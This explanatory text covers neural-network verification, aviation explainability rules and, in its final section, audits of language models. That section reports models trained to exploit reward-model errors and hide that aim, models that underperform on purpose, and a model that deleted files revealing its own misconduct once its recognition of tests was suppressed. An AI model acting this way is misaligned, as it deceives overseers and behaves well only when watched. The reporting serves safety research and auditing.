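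Katz and colleagues proved that no solver is likely to manage this quickly for every network. The verification problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is as hard as a large family of well-known puzzles for which nobody has found a fast general method. They showed how to turn one such puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. It has variables that are true or false and a list of conditions, each of which holds if at least one of three given statements about the variables is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the network computes each condition as:

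1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

For each condition, the network computes a value that is 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if all are false, then adds up these values. If there are n conditions, the 3-SAT puzzle has a solution exactly when the network's output can reach n. The full proof adds a few units to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A solver that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle fast, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

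The result concerns the worst case, so it can't be used to predict how long verifying a particular network will take. The proof also relies on the fact that anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once. Nobody knows a comparably quick way to check every claim that no counterexample exists, so an assessor has to trust the solver more when it reports that none exists.

### What Reluplex proved

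Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts with values that may violate some constraints, including the constraint that a unit's output is max(0, input), and repairs them step by step. It splits the problem into two cases, one where a unit's input is positive and one where it is not, only after repairing that unit five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds on the units' values as it runs. After splits on about 10% of the units, these bounds often determined which case applied to each of the others.

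| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, unresolved for 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder head-on: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
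| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unresolved | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Reluplex was run on 171 combinations of network and property, covering all ten properties. It proved that the property held in 130, found counterexamples in 36 and ran out of time on five. The resolved cases took about ten days of computing time. Reluplex also answered eight simpler questions, each within 93 seconds, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered three with a limit of four hours per question.

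The violation in the last row revealed an input for which the network's output differed from the table's, confirming a discrepancy already seen in simulations. Katz and colleagues say that retraining will address it.

The 35 violations in the second row are harder to judge. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is far away. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable. They may well be right, but an assessor would want their reasons on record, because it is easy to make a failing network pass by changing the requirement.

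Proving all ten properties would not show that the drone avoids collisions, because each property concerns a single piece of advice, and a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how both aircraft move. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with earlier work that analysed the flight paths for a table-based system.

### Solvers in 2026

Developers of these solvers have held a yearly competition since 2020. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) reports that the networks and properties grew in size and complexity every year up to 2022. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes the latest round, which included 13 tools.

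The competition checks the first four ACAS Xu properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 problems. Three tools solved all of them within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in 47. Some of the improvement since Reluplex comes from better hardware, because all three tools ran on machines with graphics processors. The best tools combine straight-line bounds with case splitting.

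The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition. The largest network was an image classifier with 138 million weights, roughly 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Size alone therefore limits verification less than it did in 2017. The difficulty also depends on the size of the input range and how developers trained the network. α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 problems on six much smaller image classifiers, although the organisers had deliberately included hard cases.

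The properties fall into several types. Besides ACAS Xu's rules for ranges of inputs, they include:

- **Robustness:** small changes to an input don't change the answer.
- **Monotonicity:** the output moves in a particular direction as an input rises. Collins Aerospace contributed networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, with properties of this type among others.
- **Stability:** a network that controls a small drone brings it back to a steady state.

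### Errors in the solvers

A proof may be invalid if the solver that produced it is faulty. Reluplex didn't guarantee correct results, because it used rounded numbers for speed. It measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected the error if it grew too large. This made wrong answers less likely but still possible.

In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong. One tool had 955 such answers, which its developer blames on a late bug that garbled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, and the winner had one. These counts include both invalid counterexamples and false proofs. False proofs are more dangerous because an assessor can detect an invalid counterexample by running the network, but has no such quick check for a proof.

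The competition's organisers usually don't know the right answer. If a tool reports a proof and no other tool produces a valid counterexample, they accept the proof. Some problem sets address this weakness. One consists of logic puzzles with known answers, turned into networks, and another contains counterexamples that its designers made hard for the usual search methods to find. The winning tool's only counted error was on the second set, which the tool's own team had proposed.

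Other sets give much weaker protection against false claims of proof. On 200 robustness problems for small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs and the winner reported 123. Before the competition, the designers removed images for which an attack program could find a counterexample, so a tool that always answered "proved" could have got the same score as ACT. ACT's developers may have found a better method for these networks, but the score can't establish that. On another set of image problems, ACT proved 35 properties and the winner proved 127.

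Vibecheck, the second-place tool, had no counted errors. Its team built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent. An assessor still can't rely on the competition score alone to accept its proofs. A better safeguard, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, would be to require each solver to write out its proof in a form that another program can check. The weight given to such a proof would still depend on the certification rules.

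### Why pixels make a poor specification

The head-on property can specify "straight ahead" as a range of angles because the angle to the other aircraft is one of the network's inputs. A camera network receives thousands of pixel values, and no set of ranges for those values describes a pedestrian.

Suppose two photographs of the same street differ only in that one has a pedestrian on the left and the other has the pedestrian on the right. At every pixel, at least one of them shows the empty street. If an engineer specifies a range of values for each pixel and the ranges include both photographs, they must also include a picture of the empty street. A proof that a detector reports a pedestrian for every image in those ranges would therefore show that the detector raises a false alarm. The engineer could try a more complicated rule, but a rule that separated all images with pedestrians from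 all images without them would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector.

Some researchers work around this by putting an image-generating network in front of the camera network. In one of the competition's problem sets, the generator produces a road image from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that control the rest of the scene. The camera network then estimates the distance from the image. A solver treats the two as one network and can check whether the estimate stays close to the true distance across whole ranges of the five inputs. Of the 21 problems in this set, the winner proved the property in eight, found counterexamples in 12 and left one unresolved.

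This restores a meaningful specification, but the proof covers only images that the first network can generate. If that network never generates a vehicle at night or a man in a dark coat, the proof doesn't apply to them. The assessor would have to show by testing that the generated images cover the operational design domain, which again raises the problem of whether the tests are representative.

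### What a proof of robustness establishes

Most proofs about neural networks that process camera images concern robustness. The engineer takes one image with a known label and checks whether changing each pixel value by up to ε can change the network's answer.

Suppose a small colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and each may change by up to two steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Each then has five possible values, so the range contains 5³⁰⁷² images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. A proof covers all of these images, which are far too many to test. It rules out any attack that relies on changes of this size, and it shows that camera noise below this level can't change the answer for this image.

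The proof doesn't cover a different pedestrian, or the same pedestrian one step further on. Shifting an image by a single pixel can change the pixel values at the edge of a dark coat by 100 steps or more. One of the competition's problem sets uses real camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, but at SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car moves nearly 2 metres between two camera frames.

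Robustness to larger input changes takes longer to prove. For one input to an ACAS Xu network, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove robustness to changes of up to 0.01 in each input value and about four hours for changes of up to 0.1. For another input, it proved robustness up to 0.025 and found a counterexample within 0.05. Katz and colleagues could prove robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks, because Reluplex has to compare two copies of the network.

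Training a network to be provably robust can also reduce its accuracy. The competition report describes classifiers for a standard collection of small photographs. A network trained to withstand changes of two steps classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and a solver could also prove that the answer was robust for 66.0%. The same type of network trained to withstand changes of eight steps classified 57.2% correctly, and its answer was provably robust for 35.5%.

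An assessor can use such percentages as statistical estimates of the share of road images for which a proof would succeed. Each proof is certain for its image in the sample, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the sample represents images from the road.

### Explanations that come with a proof

The same solvers can also produce explanations. The most direct kind is a smallest set of inputs that fixes the output. As long as those inputs keep their present values, the output can't change, whatever values the others take within stated limits. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe methods of this kind and contrast them with LIME and Integrated Gradients, which give no such guarantee. One version finds the explanation that minimizes a quantity the user defines, such as the number of inputs in the explanation.

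Suppose a system brakes whenever 2a + b + c is at least 2. Each input lies between 0 and 1, and all three are currently 1. Holding a at 1 guarantees braking, because 2a alone is 2. Holding b and c at 1 also guarantees it. Both {a} and {b, c} are valid explanations, but {a} is the smallest.

A simple procedure starts with all the inputs fixed and releases them one at a time. After each release, the solver checks whether the output could now change. If it could, the procedure fixes that input again. With n inputs this takes n checks, and no input in the resulting set is superfluous. But the set need not be the smallest. For example, releasing input a first leaves {b, c}, while releasing input b first leaves {a}. A search guaranteed to find the smallest set may have to examine a large share of the 2ⁿ possible sets.

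An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so there are only 32 possible sets of inputs to check. If each check took the competition's full 116 seconds, checking every set would take about an hour. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels has 8,112 values. At 100 seconds a check, the simple procedure would take more than nine days for one image, and trying all 2⁸¹¹² sets would be infeasible. Treating the image as 16 regions would reduce the simple procedure to 16 checks, or about 27 minutes, but the explanation would be coarser. None of these approaches is fast enough for a moving car. Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend formal verification mainly for safety-critical or security-critical uses because it requires so much computation.

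For an assessor, the main advantage of these explanations is that they are faithful within the stated limits if the solver is correct. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that an attribution of zero from SHAP or Integrated Gradients doesn't prove that a feature has no effect. Here, the solver has proved that the released inputs can't change the output, even if they all vary together, as long as the other inputs stay fixed.

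The guarantee applies to one input, such as one X-ray. It could prove that the network relies on the wrong things, though it doesn't show that the network relies on the right ones. If the smallest set for an X-ray contained only the pixels of the left-right marker, the marker alone would guarantee the diagnosis, however the lungs varied within the stated limits.

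## European aviation rules that separate two kinds of explainability

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, divides explainability into two parts with separate requirements. It does so because an engineer can wait days for a solver to explain one output, while a pilot deciding whether to turn may have only seconds. EASA set out the requirements in March 2024 in Issue 2 of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. The paper describes the evidence EASA expects to ask companies for. It isn't law, but EASA can apply parts of it to a particular certification project.

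### Two audiences

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an AI application produces its results, with the right level of detail and at the right time. It then splits this by audience:

| | Development and post-operation explainability | Operational explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Engineers, certification authorities, accident investigators | Pilots, air traffic controllers and other end users |
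| Information | How the application produces its results, in suitable detail | The same, but also at a time that suits the task |
| Main purposes | Link inputs to outputs, find bias and errors, support certification and investigations | Help users understand and anticipate what the system does, and contribute to trust |
| Part of the guidance | AI assurance | Human factors |
| Objectives | EXP-01 to EXP-09 | EXP-10 to EXP-19 |

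In Issue 1, EASA put both kinds of explainability in a single chapter. Under the new arrangement, a company may use the same method for both audiences, but it has to meet both sets of objectives. A clear cockpit message therefore can't replace evidence about how the network works.

Only the first three development objectives concern explanations in the usual sense. The company lists who needs explanations and how expert those people are, works out what each group needs, and documents the methods it will use. At a minimum, the explanations should strengthen the link between input and output, help detect remaining bias and support the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. EASA mentions saliency maps and pictures of filters as possible methods but doesn't prescribe any.

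The other six objectives concern confidence estimates, run-time monitors and data recording. The system should check that its inputs stay within the operational design domain and its outputs within their expected limits. It should also record enough data for investigators to reconstruct an accident. These functions don't explain why a network gave a particular output, but an assessor can test them directly, for example by feeding the monitor unsuitable images and counting how many it misses.

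### Learning assurance

Aircraft engineers normally trace requirements down to code, much as car engineers do under ISO 26262. EASA replaces the lower part of this chain with learning assurance, a planned set of activities for finding and correcting errors in the data and training. The process looks like a W, because it adds a second dip to the usual V:

1. **Requirements.** The company specifies what the AI component must do and the range of conditions in which it must do it, such as altitude, brightness and camera blur.
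2. **Data.** It sets quality requirements, then collects and labels the data and keeps a record that links each processed item to its source. It divides the data into training, validation and test sets. For safety-related uses, the test set must have no data points in common with the other two.
3. **Preparation for training.** It describes the model and the learning algorithm, sets performance targets and calculates how much worse the model could perform in use than in development.
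4. **Training.** It trains the model, compares versions on the validation set and records the results.
5. **Verification of the trained model.** It measures performance on the test set. It also tests the model with small disturbances such as sensor noise, with difficult conditions such as fog, and with inputs from outside the operational design domain.
6. **Implementation.** It converts the model to run on the aircraft's computer and checks whether the conversion has changed the model's behaviour.
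7. **Verification of the installed model.** It repeats the performance, stability and robustness tests on the converted model, then tests the model as part of the larger system.
8. **Review of the verification.** It confirms that the data covered the operational design domain and that the tests covered every requirement.

Engineers then verify the requirements on the complete system by conventional methods.

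Suppose a network has to detect aircraft against dark ground. An assessor can trace this requirement to a range of brightness, then to the images that represent that range, and finally to the number of aircraft the network missed in those images. The assessor learns what the company did to make the network meet the requirement and how well it did in tests, but not how it detects aircraft.

In step 8, EASA asks for performance results that cover every pair of operating parameters. With ten parameters, each divided into five ranges, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 25 combinations of ranges for each pair, or 1,125 combinations in total. If all ten parameters are varied together, there are nearly ten million combinations. Testing pairs is a sensible compromise, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when the sun is low, the air is hazy and the other aircraft is very small.

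The calculation in step 3 is harder. One formula that EASA gives says that, with probability of at least 1 − δ, the gap between the error rate in training and the error rate in use is smaller than:

√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

N is the number of training examples, and d, the VC dimension, measures how many different patterns that type of model can fit. With d at one million, N at ten million and δ at 0.05, the limit is 0.55. A network with a training error rate of 1% could then have an error rate of up to 56% in use. With a billion training examples, the limit would still be about 0.09.

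EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large to be useful for neural networks unless the company has an unreasonable amount of data. It suggests using a large test set instead, because the resulting limit doesn't depend on the complexity of the model. With N = 10,000 test images and δ = 0.05, the standard formula √[ln(2/δ)/(2N)] puts the measured error rate within 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence. But the images must be independent and representative of use, and meeting those conditions was the main difficulty with SMIRK's pedestrian tests.

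The agency also considers formal methods promising for robustness, but says they are currently limited to local evaluations. The ACAS Xu proofs covered wider ranges because those networks have only five inputs.

### A camera that looks for other aircraft

Between 2020 and 2021, EASA worked with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, on a neural network that detects air traffic. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the safety evidence the network would need. A camera on the aircraft's nose takes 12-megapixel images, which ordinary software cuts into square tiles. The network draws a box around each aircraft it detects and gives it a category and a confidence value. A tracker, also ordinary software, links the boxes from successive images and fills in short gaps.

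The camera is meant to add to existing collision-avoidance equipment, which relies on compatible equipment in the other aircraft. The team considered using it to advise a pilot and using it in an aircraft that flies itself, and rated the possible failures for each:

| Failure | Advising a pilot | Autonomous flight |
|---|---|---|
| Detector stops and reports it | Minor | Minor, or hazardous if another aircraft is a threat |
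| Detector stops without reporting it, no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| Detector stops without reporting it, another aircraft is a threat | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Cockpit picture of the other aircraft is missing or wrong | Minor | Does not apply |

The ratings for the advisory system assume that pilots stay as alert as they would without it. The Tempe crash is a reason to doubt this, since the operator was looking at her phone while the car drove. If pilots come to rely on the detector, a silent failure will be more dangerous than the table suggests.

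These ratings also affect whether EASA would accept the network. Aviation standards normally require software to meet assurance level A if its failure could be catastrophic and level B if it could be hazardous. EASA says it will initially reject applications whose AI components include items at either level. That seems to rule out the autonomous version for now. The advisory version might be acceptable if other equipment shares responsibility for preventing the hazardous failure. The published report omits the fault trees and assurance level assignments because they are confidential, so an outside assessor can't check this part of the argument.

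Cima and colleagues wanted most of the evidence to come from sources other than explanations. They asked for the probabilities of missed aircraft and false detections, for use in analyzing the tracker and the whole system. Monitors would check conditions such as altitude and time of day. They would also check brightness and contrast in each part of the image, because a black helicopter is hard to see against a black background. The network's confidence values would have to be calibrated.

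The team argues that learning assurance itself explains the whole system, and even that it provides "a mathematical proof of the correctness of the system". This goes too far, because the mathematics can't prove that the data are representative. If they are, it can support a statement about error rates, but a low error rate still allows errors.

### What explanations were expected to add

For single outputs, Cima and colleagues proposed a different question for each of the four possible results:

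| | Aircraft present | No aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Network reports an aircraft | Did the aircraft or its surroundings trigger the detection? | What triggered the false detection, and will similar objects do so again? |
| Network reports nothing | Why did the network miss the aircraft? | Where did the network come closest to reporting one? |

In one example, a network consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. The team suggests looking for other images that produce similar activity inside the network, to help find out whether an error is systematic or a one-off. A designer could then add pictures of cones to the training data. This method is similar to the failure clustering that IEE used for its driver-monitoring networks.

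Missed aircraft are usually more dangerous than false detections, but the team notes that many explanation methods explain only detections. Enlarging the image around a detection can confirm that an aircraft is there, but when the network detects nothing, there is no obvious part of the image to enlarge.

The team explained the network as a whole with pictures of its filters and artificial images that strongly activate part of it, but found these useful only as sanity checks. Noise in the filters can suggest that a network needs more training, but its absence doesn't show that the training was sufficient. In another test, the team generated an image to make the network as confident as possible that one area contained only background. The image still had a small helicopter-like shape because other detection boxes had influenced the process.

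For saliency maps, Cima and colleagues adopted the randomisation tests of Adebayo and colleagues and suggested that a good map might be strongest around the aircraft and weakest elsewhere. But if a network relies on the horizon, a faithful map should highlight the horizon. A company that rejects methods with such maps may end up with one whose maps always highlight the aircraft, even when the network relies on the background. A better check would be to put the same aircraft in front of different backgrounds and measure how the detections change.

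### Explanations for the pilot

In the advisory version, the pilot could see an enlarged picture of each detected aircraft. Colours could show whether the tracker had measured the aircraft's position or estimated it from earlier images. The picture helps the pilot check the network's output but does not explain how the network produced it.

Cima and colleagues rate a wrong picture as a minor failure because the pilot doesn't need the picture to avoid the other aircraft. But they also expect pilots to use it to confirm detections. If the system sends the wrong part of the image, a pilot might see empty sky and dismiss a correct warning. The minor rating is therefore safe only if pilots don't rely much on the picture.

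EASA decides how much explanation end users need by looking at what the AI does:

- **Level 1A** systems provide information without changing how the pilot works. The agency's examples include visual traffic detection. Existing cockpit design rules are enough, and the system needs no additional operational explainability.
- **Level 1B** systems help the pilot to choose, for example by suggesting an airport for a diversion. The pilot needs an explanation to judge the suggestion.
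- **Level 2** systems can act on their own under the pilot's supervision. Users also need explanations to work with the system.
- **Level 3** systems have full authority. A remote user may still need information to override the system, but if there is no user, there is nobody who needs an operational explanation.

Development explainability applies at every level, so the traffic detector still needs it.

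The right time for an explanation depends on the situation. If an AI system is about to lower the undercarriage, EASA wants it to notify the crew first, because lowering the undercarriage affects how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, an explanation may not help until afterwards. EASA also counts what pilots learn about the system in training, which it calls "latent explainability". This takes no time in flight, but it can't cover faults the trainers didn't know about.

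EASA would adjust the level of detail to the pilot's experience, the urgency of the situation and how much the pilot trusts the system. It expects pilots to accept less detail the more they trust the system, and to ask for more if they doubt it. Adjusting for trust seems risky, because a pilot who trusts the system too much would get the least information for noticing its mistakes.

Under EASA's one-sentence validity requirement, the company should ensure that the specified explanation is valid for each output relevant to the user's tasks. EASA suggests ways to meet the objectives on clarity, relevance, detail and timing, but not the one on validity, which may be the hardest to establish. When NVIDIA trained a driving model to give more convincing reasons, the reasons matched the car's planned path less often.

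A company could test an explanation's validity by changing the facts it mentions. Suppose a diversion assistant rejects the nearest airport and gives a strong crosswind as the reason. An engineer could remove the crosswind from the data and see whether the assistant then chooses that airport. If it does not, the engineer would have to check whether another factor also ruled the airport out before calling the explanation wrong. If 300 randomly chosen cases contained no errors of this kind, the 3/N rule would put the rate of wrong explanations below about 1%.

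### From guidance to regulation

EASA is now turning the guidance into rules, but most of the work is unfinished:

| Document | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper Issue 2 | Guidance on Levels 1 and 2 | Published March 2024, not binding |
| NPA 2025-07 | Detailed specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposed 10 November 2025 |
| Concept Paper Issue 3 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Proposed 3 June 2026, comments closed 12 August |
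| Second regulatory proposal | Next stage of the same rulemaking | Planned for 2026 |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Joint industry standard for developing and certifying AI in aviation | Still in development when Issue 2 appeared |

*EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a paper for a September meeting of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, describes this work. It still describes NPA 2025-07 and Issue 3 as proposals, and does not list the second regulatory proposal among recent work. It also suggests that authorities ask what expertise, documents, audit access and test evidence they need, and which parts of a system they can review directly. The answers would affect which explanation methods an authority could run itself, because several require white-box access.

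Issue 3 covers operations where the user is remote or absent, according to EASA's accompanying notice (2026). It also adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and knowledge. With no pilot to question an output, safety would have to depend more on the evidence gathered before release and on run-time monitors.

### The EU AI Act

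EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, include information that helps explain its output. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Neither article specifies an explanation method or a general pass mark.

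These requirements mostly apply to aviation indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's main aviation safety law so that the European Commission must take them into account when it makes aviation rules for AI safety components. An aircraft manufacturer would therefore follow the resulting aviation rules, which could require much more specific evidence than Articles 13 and 15 do.

For products that the Act covers directly, harmonised standards are meant to supply the missing detail. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline for these standards, and the Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk requirements. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses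 that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date is a deadline for EASA's own rules.

### The American approach

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has published general principles instead of a detailed list of objectives. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024), the agency plans to work within the existing certification system, begin with lower-risk uses and draw on industry standards. The roadmap separates AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. EASA makes a similar distinction and does not currently accept systems that keep learning.

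A company applying to EASA knows in advance that the agency will ask about the validity of explanations, even though nobody has settled how to demonstrate it. The FAA's approach avoids committing the agency to objectives that companies may be unable to meet, but gives them less to plan with. ED-324/ARP6983 could narrow this difference, because the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International are writing it together. EASA already expects industry standards to help define operating conditions and data quality, definitions that both agencies would need to assess any trained network.

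## Inspecting a language model before its release

EASA asks companies to list a network's operating conditions and test it across them. Nobody can write such a list for a large language model, a deep neural network trained on huge amounts of text, because people use the same model to draft letters, write software and run tasks on a company's computers. Developers test the model on sample conversations and tasks before release. But a capable model may be able to distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in tests weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has therefore begun to examine their internal workings for evidence that their outputs don't provide.

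### An audit of a model with a concealed aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an aim that researchers had planted in a language model. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that scores its answers. Reward models make systematic mistakes. The researchers taught their language model about such mistakes and trained it to exploit some of them, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. They also trained it to conceal this aim.

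Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the aim was. Three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*. These three had the model's weights and training data, and they looked inside the model, probed its behaviour and searched the data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and did not find the aim.

The audit shows that teams can find a hidden aim, but not how much access to the weights helped, because every team with the weights also had the training data. The comparison also depends on one team's failure. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams was going to fail, there would be a 25% chance that it was the team with the least access.

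### How a sparse autoencoder works

The teams used sparse autoencoders, among other tools. When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites the list as a combination of a few patterns, called features. Unlike Schwalbe's concept models, it needs no labelled examples.

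If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes the strength of each feature, f, and then a reconstruction of the original list, x̂:

f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

In the basic version, training adjusts W, b, V and c to make this quantity as small as possible over a large amount of text:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises an inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of V is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1.

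Suppose x = (3, 4) and the autoencoder has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can reconstruct x exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, for a total of 7, or with a strength of 5 on the third alone. Training favours the third because the total is lower. But the language model may really have combined the first two, so the shorter description doesn't necessarily match what the model computed.

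A person or another language model names a feature by reading the passages that activate it most and checking which output words it makes more likely. The name is a guess, which researchers can test by strengthening or weakening the feature and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as it should if the name is right.

### What internal access adds to an audit

Sheshadri and colleagues tested how useful such tools are on 56 language models with planted behaviours, much as earlier researchers had planted faults in image networks. The 14 behaviours included flattery, scepticism about AI regulation and a secret preference for Russia's interests. The team planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting it.

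A software agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if at least one of up to ten guesses was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 52% to 58% with the best tools. These tools used another language model to write many varied prompts and did not need the weights.

The results for the five internal tools depended on how the team had trained the model:

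| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against admitting it | Average change from adding an internal tool, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the behaviour | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 |
| Documents describing the behaviour | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

An extra tool can lower an agent's success rate because the agent has a limited budget and may use it on false leads. One internal tool pushed the models' activations towards honesty, and the models then often reported faults they didn't have. With this tool, the overall success rate fell to 22.3%.

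Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but were useful in some cases. For one model sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16, while other tools reached 14 or 15. For a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder found features related to programming problems, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code. A human specialist might have investigated those features further, so these results may understate what the tools can do.

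An audit is also harder when the model reveals its fault less openly. *AuditBench* cites another audit in which auditors could not identify deliberately underperforming models from their outputs alone. *How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models for clinical use and found that an auditor without internal access did better on models that stated their bias more often (a correlation of 0.79). Results for models that rarely reveal their faults are therefore more useful for judging whether internal tools are worth having.

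### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

A system card is a developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the company's first to include tests based on the model's internals. During training, the model increasingly remarked that a situation looked like a test, and it rarely did anything harmful when it said so. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model also recognised tests without saying so, and whether this unspoken recognition improved its behaviour. A model's written reasoning is a less reliable guide to its decisions than many researchers had hoped.

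Anthropic first trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's middle layer and compared an early version of the model with the final one. On tests designed to tempt the model into misconduct, some of the features that had grown most were related to fake or fictional content. This fitted the suspicion but didn't show that the features affected behaviour.

The next experiment weakened such features while the model was running. At every token, the researchers replaced the activations h with h − αv, where v is a feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. They tried ten features from sparse autoencoders and four directions computed more simply, by subtracting the activations for a sentence such as "The following is a real scenario" from those for the same sentence with "fictional" in place of "real".

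| Test | Normal: mentions a test | Normal: harmful actions | Harmful actions with a direction weakened | Claude Sonnet 4, unaltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios with a temptation (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that revealed its own misconduct, without mentioning a test. When the researchers weakened a direction related to testing, the model deleted the files. It may have originally refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. Weakening the direction may also have damaged the model's reasoning.

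In a control experiment, harmful actions stayed at zero when the researchers altered ten randomly chosen features by the same amount, which makes general damage a less likely explanation. But they adjusted the strength of the changes by trial and error, and the 9% is the highest of 14 results, so it probably overstates the typical effect. Anthropic also couldn't rule out that a direction combined recognition of tests with something closer to ethics.

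The features were only weakly related to ordinary behaviour. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the strength of the features predicted harmful actions only slightly better than chance.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the model's good results. Even with the features for recognising tests weakened, the model did no worse than its predecessors, so Anthropic still considered it an improvement. The difference between 9% and 11% on the first test is too small to show an improvement alone, but the research sabotage results are much clearer. Sonnet 4 might also have done worse if the researchers had weakened its recognition of tests, so the comparison may have been unfair to the newer model.

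The internal evidence therefore reduced the confidence that the clean test results deserved, but it didn't stop the release. Without that evidence, an assessor could have used the 3/N rule to put the rate of harmful actions on such prompts below 3%. The experiment shows that this limit may not apply when the model treats the situation as real.

### The system cards of 2026

In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes sparse autoencoder features as one of several practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour. Another is the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. In later cards, Anthropic used evidence from the models' internals to answer more specific questions.

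Anthropic reports that its internal analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated that the model understood that some of its reckless or destructive actions were wrong, even while carrying them out. This makes an innocent misunderstanding less likely, so clearer instructions might not be enough to prevent the behaviour. Anthropic still rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model.

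Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. The company had seen only modest effects on behaviour and treated the finding as a trend to watch.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", because Anthropic was less certain after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, kept the new rating.

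Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. An investigator with internal tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much the model's choices were shaped by recognizing that it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the transcripts scored 6 or higher, which means the evidence connected this recognition to a specific choice. The share was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

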